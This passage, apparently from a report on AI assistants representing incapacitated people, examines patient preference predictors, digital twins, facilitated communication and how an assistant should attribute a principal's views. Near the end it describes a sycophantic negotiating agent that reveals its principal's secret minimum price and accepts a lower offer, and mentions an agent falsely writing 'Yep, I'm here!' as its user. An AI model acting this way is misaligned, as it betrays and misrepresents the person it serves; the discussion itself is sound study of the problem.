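This is good evidence that a partner's guess is easy to beat on this question. How much of the model's accuracy comes from information about individuals depends on how common each answer was. If 65% of participants wanted resuscitation, always predicting "yes" would be 65% accurate, and the trained model would have improved on that by less than six points. The result also covers only one question, about a very well-known emergency treatment.

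An accuracy of 70.6% is low for an irreversible decision. Suppose the model predicts that a patient would refuse resuscitation, with a 70.6% chance of being right. By the rule given earlier for weighing two possible mistakes, withholding resuscitation has the lower expected harm only if wrongly withholding it is less than 2.4 times as bad as wrongly giving it. If the patient is likely to recover, the ratio is surely higher than that, because wrongly withholding resuscitation lets her die.

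### Whether a better guess should decide

Rid and Wendler saw three possible roles for a predictor. It could inform a discussion between the clinician and the surrogate, set a default that the surrogate may override, or set a default that stands unless someone gives a compelling reason against it. Shalowitz and colleagues had also considered letting a predictor replace surrogates.

Measuring a predictor's accuracy doesn't settle which of these roles it should have. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, a Bioethics Today editorial about personalised predictors, accepts that their designers want them to be voluntary aids. It warns that hospital staff may treat them as decisive anyway, because courts prefer substituted judgment to best interests when it is available, and because a direct, numerical answer is attractive to people facing an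 agonising choice. A more accurate predictor would make this problem worse, because people would have more reason to defer to it.

Surrogates mostly want the information without giving up the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, while five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Many thought surrogates should determine how to use the prediction, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The group is small, but its view fits that of the hospital patients described earlier, most of whom preferred their family and doctor to decide.

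Ana's assistant only makes statements, so it can tell her doctor and sister what it predicts and how weak the prediction is, and leave the decision to them.

### Predicting from the person's own writing

Critics of population predictors object that Ana's age and sex are not her reasons for anything. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor that uses the patient's own material. Its opening example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population predictor might indicate that most women like her would refuse further tube feeding, while her own writing might show that she would want it.

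With the patient's permission, or her surrogate's, developers would gather her emails, posts, health records, questionnaire answers and perhaps her browsing history. They would then fine-tune a language model on this material, repeating the medically relevant parts to give them more weight. Someone would then ask the model what treatment she would choose, how she would want others to reach the decision, and how strongly she holds each preference. The model might answer in her style, but that would not make its answers more accurate.

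Earp and colleagues think that such a predictor needs to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates, who they say perform near chance. But surrogates' 68% accuracy is well above chance for a yes-or-no question, and a personalised predictor also has to beat always guessing the more common answer, which is harder. Their case is stronger for patients who have no relatives, or whose relatives have not spoken to them for years. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply to their critics, they add that a prediction as accurate as a surrogate's could still be faster and take some of the burden off the family.

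Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype when they wrote that reply. One of the objections they answer came from Starke and Jox, who also worked on the Swiss predictor and warned that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the most frequent view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that only experiments can settle. Researchers have since run similar experiments on imitations of living people, who can be asked for their real answers.

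### What imitations of individuals achieve

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as a particular person, usually after reading a long record of what that person has said. An early result from Park and colleagues in 2024 made twins look promising. They gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people, then asked it questions from a large American opinion survey. Its answers had a relative accuracy of 85%.

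The figure of about 85% is the twin's accuracy divided by how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. If people repeat themselves 80% of the time and the twin matches them 68% of the time, the ratio is 85%. The adjustment is fair, because people's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict their answers. But both sides of the medical debate have mistakenly quoted the figure as the share of questions the twins answered correctly.

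In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They then put the questions from 19 new studies to both the same people and their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, on topics from luxury goods to hiring algorithms.

The accuracy of each answer was one minus the size of the twin's error as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that says 6 when the person says 5 scores 0.833. For each question, the team also measured how well the twins' answers correlated with the real answers across people. They then repeated the test with models that had less information.

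| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins beat random answers by 0.119, but a model given no information about the person beat random answers by 0.105. It could predict what people generally say, and an answer near the average is rarely far off. The difference between the full twins and the demographic ones was not statistically significant.

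The correlations are more favourable to the twins, rising from 0.080 to 0.197 as the model learns more about each person, so the 500 answers do help it tell people apart. But 0.197 is still weak. A twin may be close to Ana simply because she is close to the average, and it will go wrong where she differs from it, which is where she most needs a representative.

Park's team reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by giving the answers almost anybody would, such as agreeing more with "I care about my family" than with "I enjoy starting arguments". Peng and colleagues also point out that nobody outside Park's team can check how far the interviews had already covered the survey questions.

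A newer study, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), found a similar gap when testing six models on 17 tasks with the same people's data. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but correlations across people for a single item were mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. Correlations within one person's set of answers were medium to large.

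The twins also made more textbook-rational choices than people do. In a vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse, partly because harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. For five of the models, the refusal rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. A representative that underestimates how often people refuse a beneficial treatment would make the same mistake about dialysis, even though the two decisions differ.

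When Zhang and Ma had models predict a person's answers to personality questions, giving them a selection of closely related facts about the person worked far better than giving them demographics alone, and nearly as well as giving them all the available information. None of the models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and a stronger one might do better with the same data. DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of the newer models tested, reproduced 11 of 16 human biases, while the others reproduced five to seven, but it was no more accurate about individuals than the best older model.

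### Marchegiani's dilemma

The retrieval system that Marchegiani proposes quotes the patient instead of answering for her. It searches her files by meaning rather than exact words. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the doctor's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and sorts them into those for and against the treatment.

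She defends this design with a dilemma about generated predictions. In her example, Alice is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash, and would be paralysed for life if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier Alice had told a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and "hooked to a machine". A personalised model would correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her message already makes that clear. The message also shows that she was speaking recently, seriously and to somebody she trusted, which the model's answer leaves out.

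Now suppose that Alice never wrote anything about illness, religion or death. The model will still produce an answer, but it will come from what people in general say. A population predictor's answers also come from there, but openly, whereas answers from a model trained on Alice's files appear to be based on information about her. So generating an answer is misleading unless there is good evidence for it, in which case it is unnecessary.

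The weak point is the claim that these are the only two cases. Much of what we know about people comes from clues that would prove little on their own. The systematic review *Reconstruction of patients' treatment preferences in disorders of consciousness* reports that when a patient has left no statement, relatives reason from such clues, including her life history and personality, and may conclude that she "would not have been able to deal with illness or disability".

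Suppose a more thorough search of Ana's mailbox turns up three such clues. She finished a painful course of physiotherapy without missing a session. She told tenants complaining about scaffolding that it was "only till June". She once took a tedious job for a year to pay off a debt. None of these messages mentions dialysis, so a search for messages close in meaning to that word might never find them, but they all suggest that she tolerates unpleasant things if they are temporary.

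To combine clues, start with the odds that she would accept and multiply by how much more likely each clue is if she would accept than if she would refuse. If the odds start out even and each clue is one and a half times as likely for someone who would accept, then

1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4,

which is a probability of 77%. A single clue would give only 60%. So the critics of the dilemma are right that several clues can support a conclusion that no one quotation does.

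But the calculation holds only if the clues are independent. If all three just show that Ana likes to appear stoical in writing, they count as one clue, and the probability falls back to 60%. The 1.5 is also a guess, because nobody has surveyed how people who finish their physiotherapy feel about dialysis.

The experiments suggest that combining clues works when they are closely related to the question. In the kidney-allocation study described earlier, 20 of a person's choices were enough for a small neural network to predict most of the others. Peng and colleagues gave their twins 25 times as many answers, mostly on other subjects, and gained very little accuracy. The dilemma is therefore too strict for closely related evidence, but its caution is reasonable for most of what a mailbox contains.

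A model can also cite evidence for its prediction. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a refusal and cites a dated email the patient wrote after a friend's father had a stroke, saying he would never want to live like that. They rightly say that people can then judge whether the reason is good. But a language model can cite an email that had no influence on its prediction.

A better check is to remove the evidence and ask again. The assistant can ask the model the doctor's question with all of Ana's mail, then with only her demographic details, and then with nothing about her, as Peng and colleagues did. If the answer stays the same, it was never based on her. If it changes, the assistant can remove messages a few at a time until it finds the ones the answer depends on, and show those to the doctor. It should also check that the answer stays the same when the question is reworded.

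Retrieval can miss passages, and it leaves a tired family with more to interpret. It also exposes private messages, so Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

### Who gets the wrong prediction

An average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 90% of patients belong to a group in which 80% would refuse a treatment, and the other 10% belong to a group in which only 30% would. A rule that always predicts refusal is right 75% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time for the smaller group, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin flip.

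A weakness of the rule that matched surrogates in 2007 is that Shalowitz and colleagues based it on the American public as a whole. They acknowledged that some cultural and religious groups have systematically different preferences about treatment at the end of life. Language models are trained on data that represents some cultures much better than others, and a personalised model with little information about a person will rely on that data. Peng and colleagues list stereotyping and unequal representation among the distortions they found in digital twins.

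Adding group membership to the model fixes part of the problem. In the example above, the model could learn to predict acceptance for the smaller group and would then be right about 70% of its members. For the other 30%, doctors would receive a prediction, based on their patients' group, that these patients want a treatment they would refuse.

Relatives' predictions can be biased too. *The effects of race on patient preferences* compared 34 black and 34 white dialysis patients with similar backgrounds, and their spouses. The two groups of patients did not differ significantly in whether they would want to continue dialysis under various conditions, but black spouses were more likely than white spouses to think the patient would want to continue. Differences in how the spouses saw the patient's health and in the burden of caring explained much of this gap. With so few patients, the study could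 have missed a real difference between the two groups' preferences, but it shows that spouses can introduce a bias that may not exist in the patients' own preferences.

### Three answers about dialysis

Ana's doctor needs to know whether she would accept a few weeks of dialysis. If her kidneys don't recover, he will later need to know whether she would accept it for life. The three methods answer these questions differently, and the March interview from the other version of her story shows what she would have said.

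| | A few weeks | For life |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The email to her sister, filed under "against" | The same email, filed under "against" |
| Population rule | Yes | Yes |
| Personalised prediction (invented) | Yes, 88% | No, 65% |
| Ana, when asked in March | Yes | No |

Retrieval finds the right email but misclassifies it for the question about a few weeks, because the email concerns a permanent condition. The classification is reasonable for the question about life.

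Under the population rule, the answer to both is yes, because a person on dialysis can still reason, remember and communicate. The rule doesn't account for spending several days a week attached to a machine, which is what Ana minds. More specific statistics would help, but the available ones fit her badly. Relias Media's *For Most Patients on Dialysis, Religious/Spiritual Beliefs Are Important* reports a survey of 937 dialysis patients in which those with stronger religious or spiritual beliefs were less likely to have considered stopping. The survey leaves out everyone who refused dialysis at the outset.

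The personalised prediction gets both answers right, but this is weak evidence that the model understands Ana. Suppose the assistant removes some of the information about her. Without the messages about physiotherapy, scaffolding and the tedious job, the model's estimate that she would accept a few weeks of dialysis falls only from 88% to 83%. With no information about her at all, it is 85%, so the model would predict "yes" for almost anyone with a good prognosis. The predicted "no" to dialysis for life changes to "yes" when the assistant removes the email to her sister, so that prediction depends on one message, which the doctor could read for himself.

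So the assistant should not tell the doctor that it has predicted Ana's wishes from six years of correspondence. For tonight's question, it should still just send him the email with its context. If he wants more, it can say that most people accept life-saving treatment when recovery is likely, and that it has found little to suggest Ana is different. This describes most people, and he probably knows it already.

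If her kidneys fail permanently, the methods give different predictions, and the difference matters. The email deserves more weight than the population rule here because she was writing about this condition. But it is still one remark made in distress, and dialysis can keep her alive until she is awake enough to answer.

The doctor will probably ask Ana's sister as well. In Pruchno, Rovine and colleagues' *Stability and change in patient preferences and spouse substituted judgments* (2008), dialysis patients and their spouses agreed poorly about when the patient would want to continue dialysis. The best predictor of what patients wanted a year later was what they had said themselves the first time. Ana's sister is still worth asking, because she may remember a conversation that isn't in the mailbox. The doctor should first ask her what Ana would say, and only then ask what she wants for Ana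 or show her the model's answer.

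## Wording the statement and showing whose words they are

Suppose Ana's assistant has her letter about the developer and is telling the board where she stands. If it writes "I'm against selling", board members will think Ana is writing to them herself. "Ana is against selling" suggests that somebody asked her recently. Only "In November 2025 Ana wrote that she was against selling to a developer" shows that the assistant is relying on an old letter about a different buyer.

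### When ghostwriting is acceptable

Politicians read out speeches that their staff wrote, and few listeners feel cheated, because everybody knows that speechwriters exist. People mostly want to know what a president is committing herself to, not who thought of the phrasing. She has read the speech, could have changed it, and will have to answer for it. Memoirs work in much the same way. The ghostwriter interviews the client, drafts chapters in the first person and sends them back for correction. People laughed when the basketball player Charles Barkley complained in 1991 that his autobiography had misquoted him, because he could have read it before it was published.

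Office letters have conventions for weaker kinds of approval. A secretary who signs for an absent manager writes "p.p." beside the signature, so the recipient can see that someone else signed. Some older business letters carried the line "dictated but not read" to warn the recipient that the sender had composed the letter but never checked it.

The named person's approval is not always enough. Court documents made public in 2009 showed that ghostwriters paid by the drug company Wyeth had helped produce 26 medical papers favourable to hormone therapy. Academics had put their names to the papers, and doctors reading them took those names as evidence that an independent expert had done the work. Hidden authorship misleads an audience that relies on who composed the text, which is true of a journal's readers but mostly not of a politician's audience.

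The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to meet four criteria. An author must have contributed substantially to the study's design, data or interpretation; drafted the paper or critically revised it; approved the final version; and agreed to be accountable for the work. Contributors who don't meet all four belong in the acknowledgements. The committee also says an AI tool can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility.

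If the assistant drafts a statement about the housing charity's offer while Ana is sedated, her old letters might count as a contribution. But she hasn't revised or approved the draft, and she can't agree to answer for it, so she meets at most one of the four authorship criteria. The assistant can't be the author either. The criteria are for research papers, but they show how little of an author's role Ana has in a statement written in her name while she is unconscious.

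In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Étienne Brown (2026) discusses Fisher's argument that people who prompt a model have too little control over its text to be its sole authors, but that the text becomes attributable to them if they adopt it. Brown asks what counts as adopting it, and why pasting a paragraph into a post would be enough if posting a deepfake is not. The question is easier in Ana's case, because she can't adopt anything until she wakes. Until then, the assistant can pass on words she has already approved or speak about her in its own name. If it writes new sentences and sends them as hers, it acts as a ghostwriter without the client's review that justifies ghostwriting.

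### The interpreter's rule

Court interpreters have a problem closer to the assistant's, because a witness who speaks no English cannot check what the interpreter tells the jury. The interpreter still speaks in the first person, saying "I saw him leave" rather than "She says she saw him leave".

Professional codes let a court interpreter speak as "I" for a witness because they forbid almost everything a ghostwriter does. The interpreter may not add, omit, explain or improve. If the witness hesitates, swears or contradicts herself, the interpreter must do the same in English. An interpreter who misses a word asks for it again instead of guessing. When she speaks for herself, she calls herself "the interpreter" so that readers of the transcript don't mistake her remarks for the witness's.

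Even small improvements to a person's wording can change how others judge them. For *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson played mock jurors two English versions of the same testimony, one with the witness's polite forms and one without. The jurors found the witness more convincing, competent and trustworthy when the interpreter had kept the politeness. An assistant that makes Ana's blunt letter more diplomatic could change the board's opinion of her in the same way.

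An interpreter always translates something the witness has just said. Likewise, an assistant should write "I" for Ana only when each sentence it sends is based on a sentence of hers. Someone in court may also know both languages and object to a mistake. Including the date and source of Ana's words gives the board a similar chance to check the assistant.

### How helpers came to speak for their clients

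In *facilitated communication* (FC), a facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person points at letters. In the 1970s Rosemary Crossley, who worked at an institution for severely disabled children in Melbourne, began helping residents communicate this way. One of them, Anne McDonald, won a court case in 1979 to leave the institution and later wrote a book with Crossley. Douglas Biklen, a professor of education at Syracuse University, saw the method in Australia and described it in the *Harvard Educational Review* in 1990.

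FC spread quickly through American schools and centres. People whom doctors had considered severely intellectually disabled seemed to be typing fluent sentences, schoolwork and poems. One supporter told Education Week (1992) that they were "allowing these kids to be part of the world". Another educator in the same report was comfortable using a method before scientists had validated it.

Some of the typed messages accused relatives of sexual abuse. In 1992 Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, was facilitating for 16-year-old Betsy Wheaton when the messages accused Wheaton's family, and the authorities removed her from her home. Howard Shane, a communication specialist, then tested the pair by showing them pictures. When the pictures differed, the typed answers matched what Boynton had seen. Boynton gave up the method and later wrote about her mistake. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*,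 by Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, cites Boynton and reports that facilitators appear unaware that they are writing the messages and are surprised by the evidence.

A person can make small movements without noticing them, as people do with a Ouija board. A facilitator who expects the next letter to be E may guide the client's hand towards it and feel as if the client is moving it. The more fluent the result, the more strongly she believes that the client was intelligent all along.

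### What the different pictures revealed

Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz ran one of the first controlled American tests of FC and published it in 1993. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of FC, describes the test in detail. Staff at the O.D. Heck Center in Schenectady, New York, were already using FC with 25 autistic people and expected the test to support the method. They selected nine facilitators who believed firmly in FC and 12 clients who could apparently type at least single words with help. Nine of these clients seemed to produce full sentences or extended conversations.

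The researchers set up a screen to control what each person saw, and asked the client to name or describe a picture of an everyday object. The objects in this table are examples.

| Condition | Client sees | Facilitator sees | What an answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitated | Cup | No picture | "Cup" could come only from the client, apart from a lucky guess |
| Not facilitated | Cup | No picture, and no touching | Whether the client can answer without physical help |
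| Same picture | Cup | Cup | "Cup" could come from either of them |
| Different pictures | Cup | Key | "Cup" points to the client, "key" to the facilitator |

Judges unfamiliar with facilitated communication scored 180 trials and found no clear case of a client naming a picture that only the client had seen. According to Saloviita and colleagues, clients and their facilitators typed the right name only when both had seen the same picture. When they had seen different pictures, they sometimes typed the name of the facilitator's picture.

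Supporters objected that autistic people may have trouble finding words, especially under pressure. This could explain silence or a wrong word, but not why a client typed the name of a picture on the other side of the screen. Another experiment addressed the complaint about artificial conditions. According to an abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, researchers showed 23 people a picture and named it aloud while the facilitator was out of the room. When the facilitator, whom the client had chosen, came back and helped with the typing in their usual setting, none of the 23 named the picture accurately.

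In the O.D. Heck test, facilitators told the clients that the aim was to show that their typing was real, and asked if they would take part. All 12 agreed, by facilitated typing. The centre sensibly got permission from parents, guardians or a committee too, since the typed consent may have come from the facilitators. Similarly, the assistant can't check a draft by asking itself whether Ana would approve it, because the answer would come from the same model that wrote the draft.

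The different-pictures condition is the most useful for testing an AI. Ordinary conversations are like the same-picture condition, because Ana's record, the model's own expectations and the board's hints often point to the same answer. If the model's default opinion matches Ana's on 80 of 100 questions, an assistant that never opened her mailbox would still get those 80 right, so only the other 20 can show whether it is using her record.

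A tester can also create such cases by replacing Ana's letter, in a copy of the mailbox, with one that welcomes a developer because the tenants want to move. If the assistant still reports that Ana opposed the developer, it is supplying that view itself. Removing the letter, as the previous section suggested, reveals less when Ana's view is also the common one, because the answer might stay the same even if the assistant had relied on her letter. The tester should also plant a hint in the question, such as "I assume Ana is keen?", to see whether the answer follows the letter or the person asking.

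The American Psychological Association resolved in 1994 that scientists had not demonstrated that facilitated communication worked, and the main American association of speech therapists has since told its members not to use it, but some people kept using it. In 2015 a New Jersey jury convicted Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor, of sexually assaulting a disabled man who she believed had typed his consent with her help. An appeals court overturned the conviction, and in 2018 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Her sincerity and years of study did not protect him, because all her evidence of what he wanted came from typing she had assisted by hand.

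### Khan, Pelkey and Zhang

Three public figures created with AI show how much difference the principal's own contribution makes.

Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison in December 2023 when his party played a four-minute speech in a clone of his voice at an online rally. The party said staff had expanded, in his style, notes he sent through his lawyers. Captions identified the voice as AI and the notes as his. After the February 2024 election, the party released another AI-voiced speech, in which he claimed victory.

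Politicians often give their speechwriters only notes, and Khan could have disowned a speech through his lawyers. But he did not review the final text. Listeners also couldn't see his notes, so they couldn't tell his claims from his staff's. Publishing the notes with the speech would have helped more than a better imitation of his voice.

Christopher Pelkey supplied much less. Gabriel Horcasitas shot him dead in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021 and was convicted of manslaughter. Before the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, was struggling to write a statement to the court. In OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), she recalls hearing her brother's voice in her head, telling her what he would say. She wrote a script for him and used AI to make a video of him speaking it. She had the figure say that it was "recreated through AI", tell Horcasitas that he believed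 in forgiveness, and call the video "a true representation" of who he was.

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI." He felt the forgiveness was genuine and remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available and more than the prosecutors had requested.

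In September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and the video matched something he had written. Both the state and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales, as Mealey's reported in *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The judges replied that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed he would have said and his own voice and opinions. They added that "no disclaimer could cure that error". They did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video.

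The court could not determine how the video had affected the sentence. The video presented the victim as forgiving, yet the sentence was long, so it isn't obvious whether the video lengthened or shortened it. Wales told Gault, for *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026), that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but in the extract in the court's opinion he refers to it several times. The ruling is about fairness to a defendant in one state and does not govern what an assistant tells a board, but the judges' point about attribution is convincing in other settings too. Being close to someone is weak evidence of knowing what they would want said, since relatives often mispredict each other's wishes.

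Wales is ready to read the same script herself at the new hearing. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." The script will still be her guess at what her brother would say, but the judge will see that it comes from his sister and can weigh it accordingly.

Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese education adviser who told families which universities and degrees to choose, died in March 2026. Developers used his large public record of books, interviews and speeches to build AI personas that gave new advice under his name. One post about them appeared, by its own count, only sixteen days after his death. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) analysed 115 posts about these personas on the social network Xiaohongshu, along with many of the comments.

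Zhang's advice depended on admissions rules and job markets, which change every year. The persona's advice becomes outdated unless someone updates it, but that person then decides what Zhang now appears to think. One developer proposed collecting other people's experiences, rewriting them in the style of Zhang's training material and training the model further on them. One user found that the persona merely repeated his own preference in Zhang's style. Some commenters defended the personas because they were free and helped families who couldn't afford an adviser, but one worried that listeners would accept statements Zhang would never have made.

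These posts don't show how many families followed the advice or how it turned out, but they do show that a large record doesn't solve the problem of wording. An honest developer could still offer "questions based on Zhang's published method, with this year's figures". A family could then judge the method and the figures separately, without believing that Zhang had seen the figures or their child's results.

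| | What the principal supplied | Who composed the new words | Could the principal object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | Notes for the speech, according to his party | Party staff | Yes, through his lawyers |
| Pelkey | Nothing for this occasion | His sister | No |
| Zhang | Books, interviews and speeches, but no answers to the new questions | Developers, their models and sometimes the users | No |

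### Four ways to word it

The order of precedence set out earlier decides what the assistant can claim. The assistant then needs a form of words that doesn't claim more. Four are enough for most replies:

| Form | When to use it | Example for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation with date | Her own words bear on the question | "On 14 November 2025, about the developer's offer, Ana wrote: 'Our tenants would lose their homes.'" |
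| Report of a stated view | She stated the view, but at length or in several places | "In her letters of autumn 2025, Ana opposed selling to a developer." |
| Labelled inference with its basis | She never addressed the question, but the record supports an answer | "Ana hasn't commented on the charity's offer. From her letters, her assistant infers that she would ask whether tenants could stay." |
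| Abstention | The record supports no answer, or the assistant may not give one | "Ana's assistant doesn't know what she thinks of this offer." |

A report should keep the past tense. "Ana opposes a sale" presents her opposition in November as her position today. It should also keep the strength of her words, so "I won't" must not become "She would prefer not to". If the assistant combines several letters that conflict, it needs to report the conflict.

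The assistant should give the basis for an inference in the same sentence, so that the audience can disagree with the reasoning. If it only adds "probably", the board has to accept or reject its judgment as a whole. A board member who reads "from her letters" can ask to see the letters, and may remember that Ana said something different at a meeting.

An AI abstaining from answering for its principal is different from the principal refusing to answer. "Ana declined to comment" would be false if nobody could ask her.

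### Her "I", her voice and a label

Some families might prefer a warmer style. For *Beyond Authenticity*, Li, Wu and colleagues built an avatar with the lead author's face and voice. Five of the researchers then imagined using something like it with their own distant families. They liked the idea of an avatar that kept a conversation going when a relative was tired or in another time zone. One wanted it to "report good news and hide bad news", and in some cases they would have hidden that it was artificial.

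The researchers see this as care, but five people imagining their own families can't show how parents would feel on discovering that their daughter had not written to them for a month. The participants were enthusiastic, but one complained that the avatar was "saying things I wouldn't say", and participants felt that the person it portrayed would still be held responsible. They were reluctant to let it handle conflict or serious family decisions. Some wanted small imperfections left in as a reminder that they were talking to a machine.

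A traveller who returns on Friday can correct a cheerful message her avatar sent on Tuesday. But if Ana's assistant sends her brother a warm note in the first person while she is in intensive care, he may think she is well enough to write and decide not to visit. The Muse agent caused trouble without a cloned voice, just by writing "Yep, I'm here!" to a buyer.

A cloned voice adds more than the pronoun does. A letter leaves tone partly to the reader, but a recording has to sound calm or worried, sure or hesitant, and Ana didn't choose how hers would sound. Judge Lang's praise for Pelkey's forgiveness was a response to a performance by Wales and her software. A human interpreter avoids some of this confusion by speaking in her own voice, so everyone can hear that two people are involved.

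A cloned voice can still faithfully deliver someone's own words. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress whose illness had badly affected her speech, used an AI version of her voice to address the House. She was present and had chosen what to say. It would be similar if Ana had written a message to the tenants and asked the assistant to play it in her voice, provided the recording began with the date she wrote it. The assistant should write anything it infers in the third person, without imitating her voice.

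A label should identify the speaker as an AI and explain where the content came from. At the start of the Pelkey video, viewers learned only that software had produced the figure. As the lawyer Evan Brown explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026), this didn't correct the false attribution, because the video still presented Stacey Wales's words as her brother's. A sentence such as "Stacey Wales wrote these words" would have been more informative than "recreated through AI", although the court might still have objected to hearing them spoken by his likeness.

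The opposite failure is to present a person's own words without disclosing that an AI is speaking them. KVIA mentions a plaintiff in New York who tried to have an AI avatar argue his case without first making clear that it wasn't a real person. The appellate judge quickly stopped it. The court was entitled to know who or what was addressing it, even if every argument was the plaintiff's own.

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, with duties for providers, platforms and users, but labels may have little effect on what people believe. Shi and DiFranzo cite three experiments with AI-written science texts in which the type of disclaimer had no consistent main effect on credibility. The assistant therefore shouldn't rely on a footer to correct a confident first-person message. Every sentence has to be accurate without the label.

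### What the assistant can leave out

No reply can include the whole record. An omission misleads if knowing what was left out would change the audience's conclusion about Ana's view or how much they rely on it. The board needs to know that her letter was about a developer, but not which search program found it.

The doctor's case is more dangerous. If he reads Ana's "I couldn't live like that" without learning that she was talking about her friend's permanent illness, he may think she objected to any dialysis at all. If the assistant isn't allowed to share the context, for example because it would expose the friend's illness, it should describe the context without identifying anyone. If that is impossible, it should withhold the quotation.

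Qualifications also disappear as people pass a statement on. Suppose each person who repeats "Ana would probably agree" keeps the word "probably" 70% of the time. After three retellings, the word remains only 34% of the time (0.7³). A qualification is harder to lose if the sentence doesn't work without it. Cutting one word turns "Ana would probably agree" into "Ana would agree", but reducing "Ana's assistant infers from a 2025 letter that she would agree" to the same claim takes deliberate editing.

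Too many qualifications can also mislead. If Ana signed a valid refusal of a treatment, the assistant should not write that she "may have had reservations" about it, because the doctor might then treat her decision as a guess that he can override.

### An answer for the reporter

Under the permissions described earlier, the assistant couldn't write to reporters. Suppose instead that Ana had let it answer press questions using only what she had already said in public, and that the local *Gazette* had printed her letter about the developer. A reporter now asks what she thinks of the housing charity's offer and wants a quotation by six o'clock.

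The assistant could send a quotation with its date:

> Ana wrote about a developer's offer in a letter that the *Gazette* printed on 14 November 2025: "I won't vote to sell to a developer. Our tenants would lose their homes." She has made no statement about the housing charity's offer.

The reporter can check every word, and the letter is already public. But by choosing this passage, the assistant suggests it is relevant to the charity's offer. If an editor cuts the final sentence, readers will probably think Ana opposes the charity. The quotation is useful mainly if the reporter already plans to use the letter, because the assistant can then supply its date and subject.

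A report of her stated view would be shorter:

> In November 2025 Ana opposed selling to a developer because she believed tenants would lose their homes. She has said nothing about the charity's offer.

The paraphrase is accurate but worse than Ana's own two sentences. It is no shorter, and the reporter might put quotation marks around the assistant's phrasing.

The assistant could also offer an inference:

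> Ana has made no statement about the charity's offer. Her AI assistant infers from her published letter that she would want to know whether tenants could stay.

That is probably true, but almost any co-operative chair would want to know the same thing, so it tells readers little about Ana. In print it could easily become "Chair wants guarantees for tenants" while the board is still negotiating, and the charity would read that as a demand. The permission also covers only what Ana has said in public, not what the assistant infers. The assistant might offer this inference to the board if she had allowed it, but it should not send it to a newspaper.

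That leaves abstention:

> This is Ana's AI assistant. Ana is unavailable and has not seen your question. She has made no statement about the housing charity's offer.

This is the reply to send. It doesn't reveal that Ana is ill, and "has not seen your question" makes it harder for the reporter to write that she declined to comment. If the reporter then asks about the November letter, the assistant can send the dated quotation with its context. Otherwise the story will have to run without a quotation from her, although the board can provide one in its own name.

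## Holding to the person's position in live and lengthy exchanges

Suppose the reporter gets the assistant's three short sentences and writes back, "So she isn't against it, then?" Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong, and repeating the first message would sound evasive. The assistant can check a single statement against the record before sending it, but each reply invites another question, often one further from anything Ana wrote. The reporter can also repeat the question, mention a deadline or sound disappointed, and will probably be friendlier if the answer suits him.

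### Helping the wrong person

Because developers train models partly on human judgments, models tend to defer to whoever is speaking, a habit researchers call *sycophancy*. With a single user, sycophancy mainly makes answers less truthful. When a model talks to a buyer for Ana, it can also make the model give up her position. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, call sycophancy the root cause of disloyalty in such agents, but they do not test the claim by training models without it.

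In the main example, a woman asks $15,000 for her car and tells her agent not to reveal that she would take as little as $12,000 or that she is keen to sell. The buyer asks for her lowest price, and the agent discloses the $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, take it or leave it. In its second reply, the agent says that this works, although it is $500 below her minimum, and adds that she seems pretty motivated.

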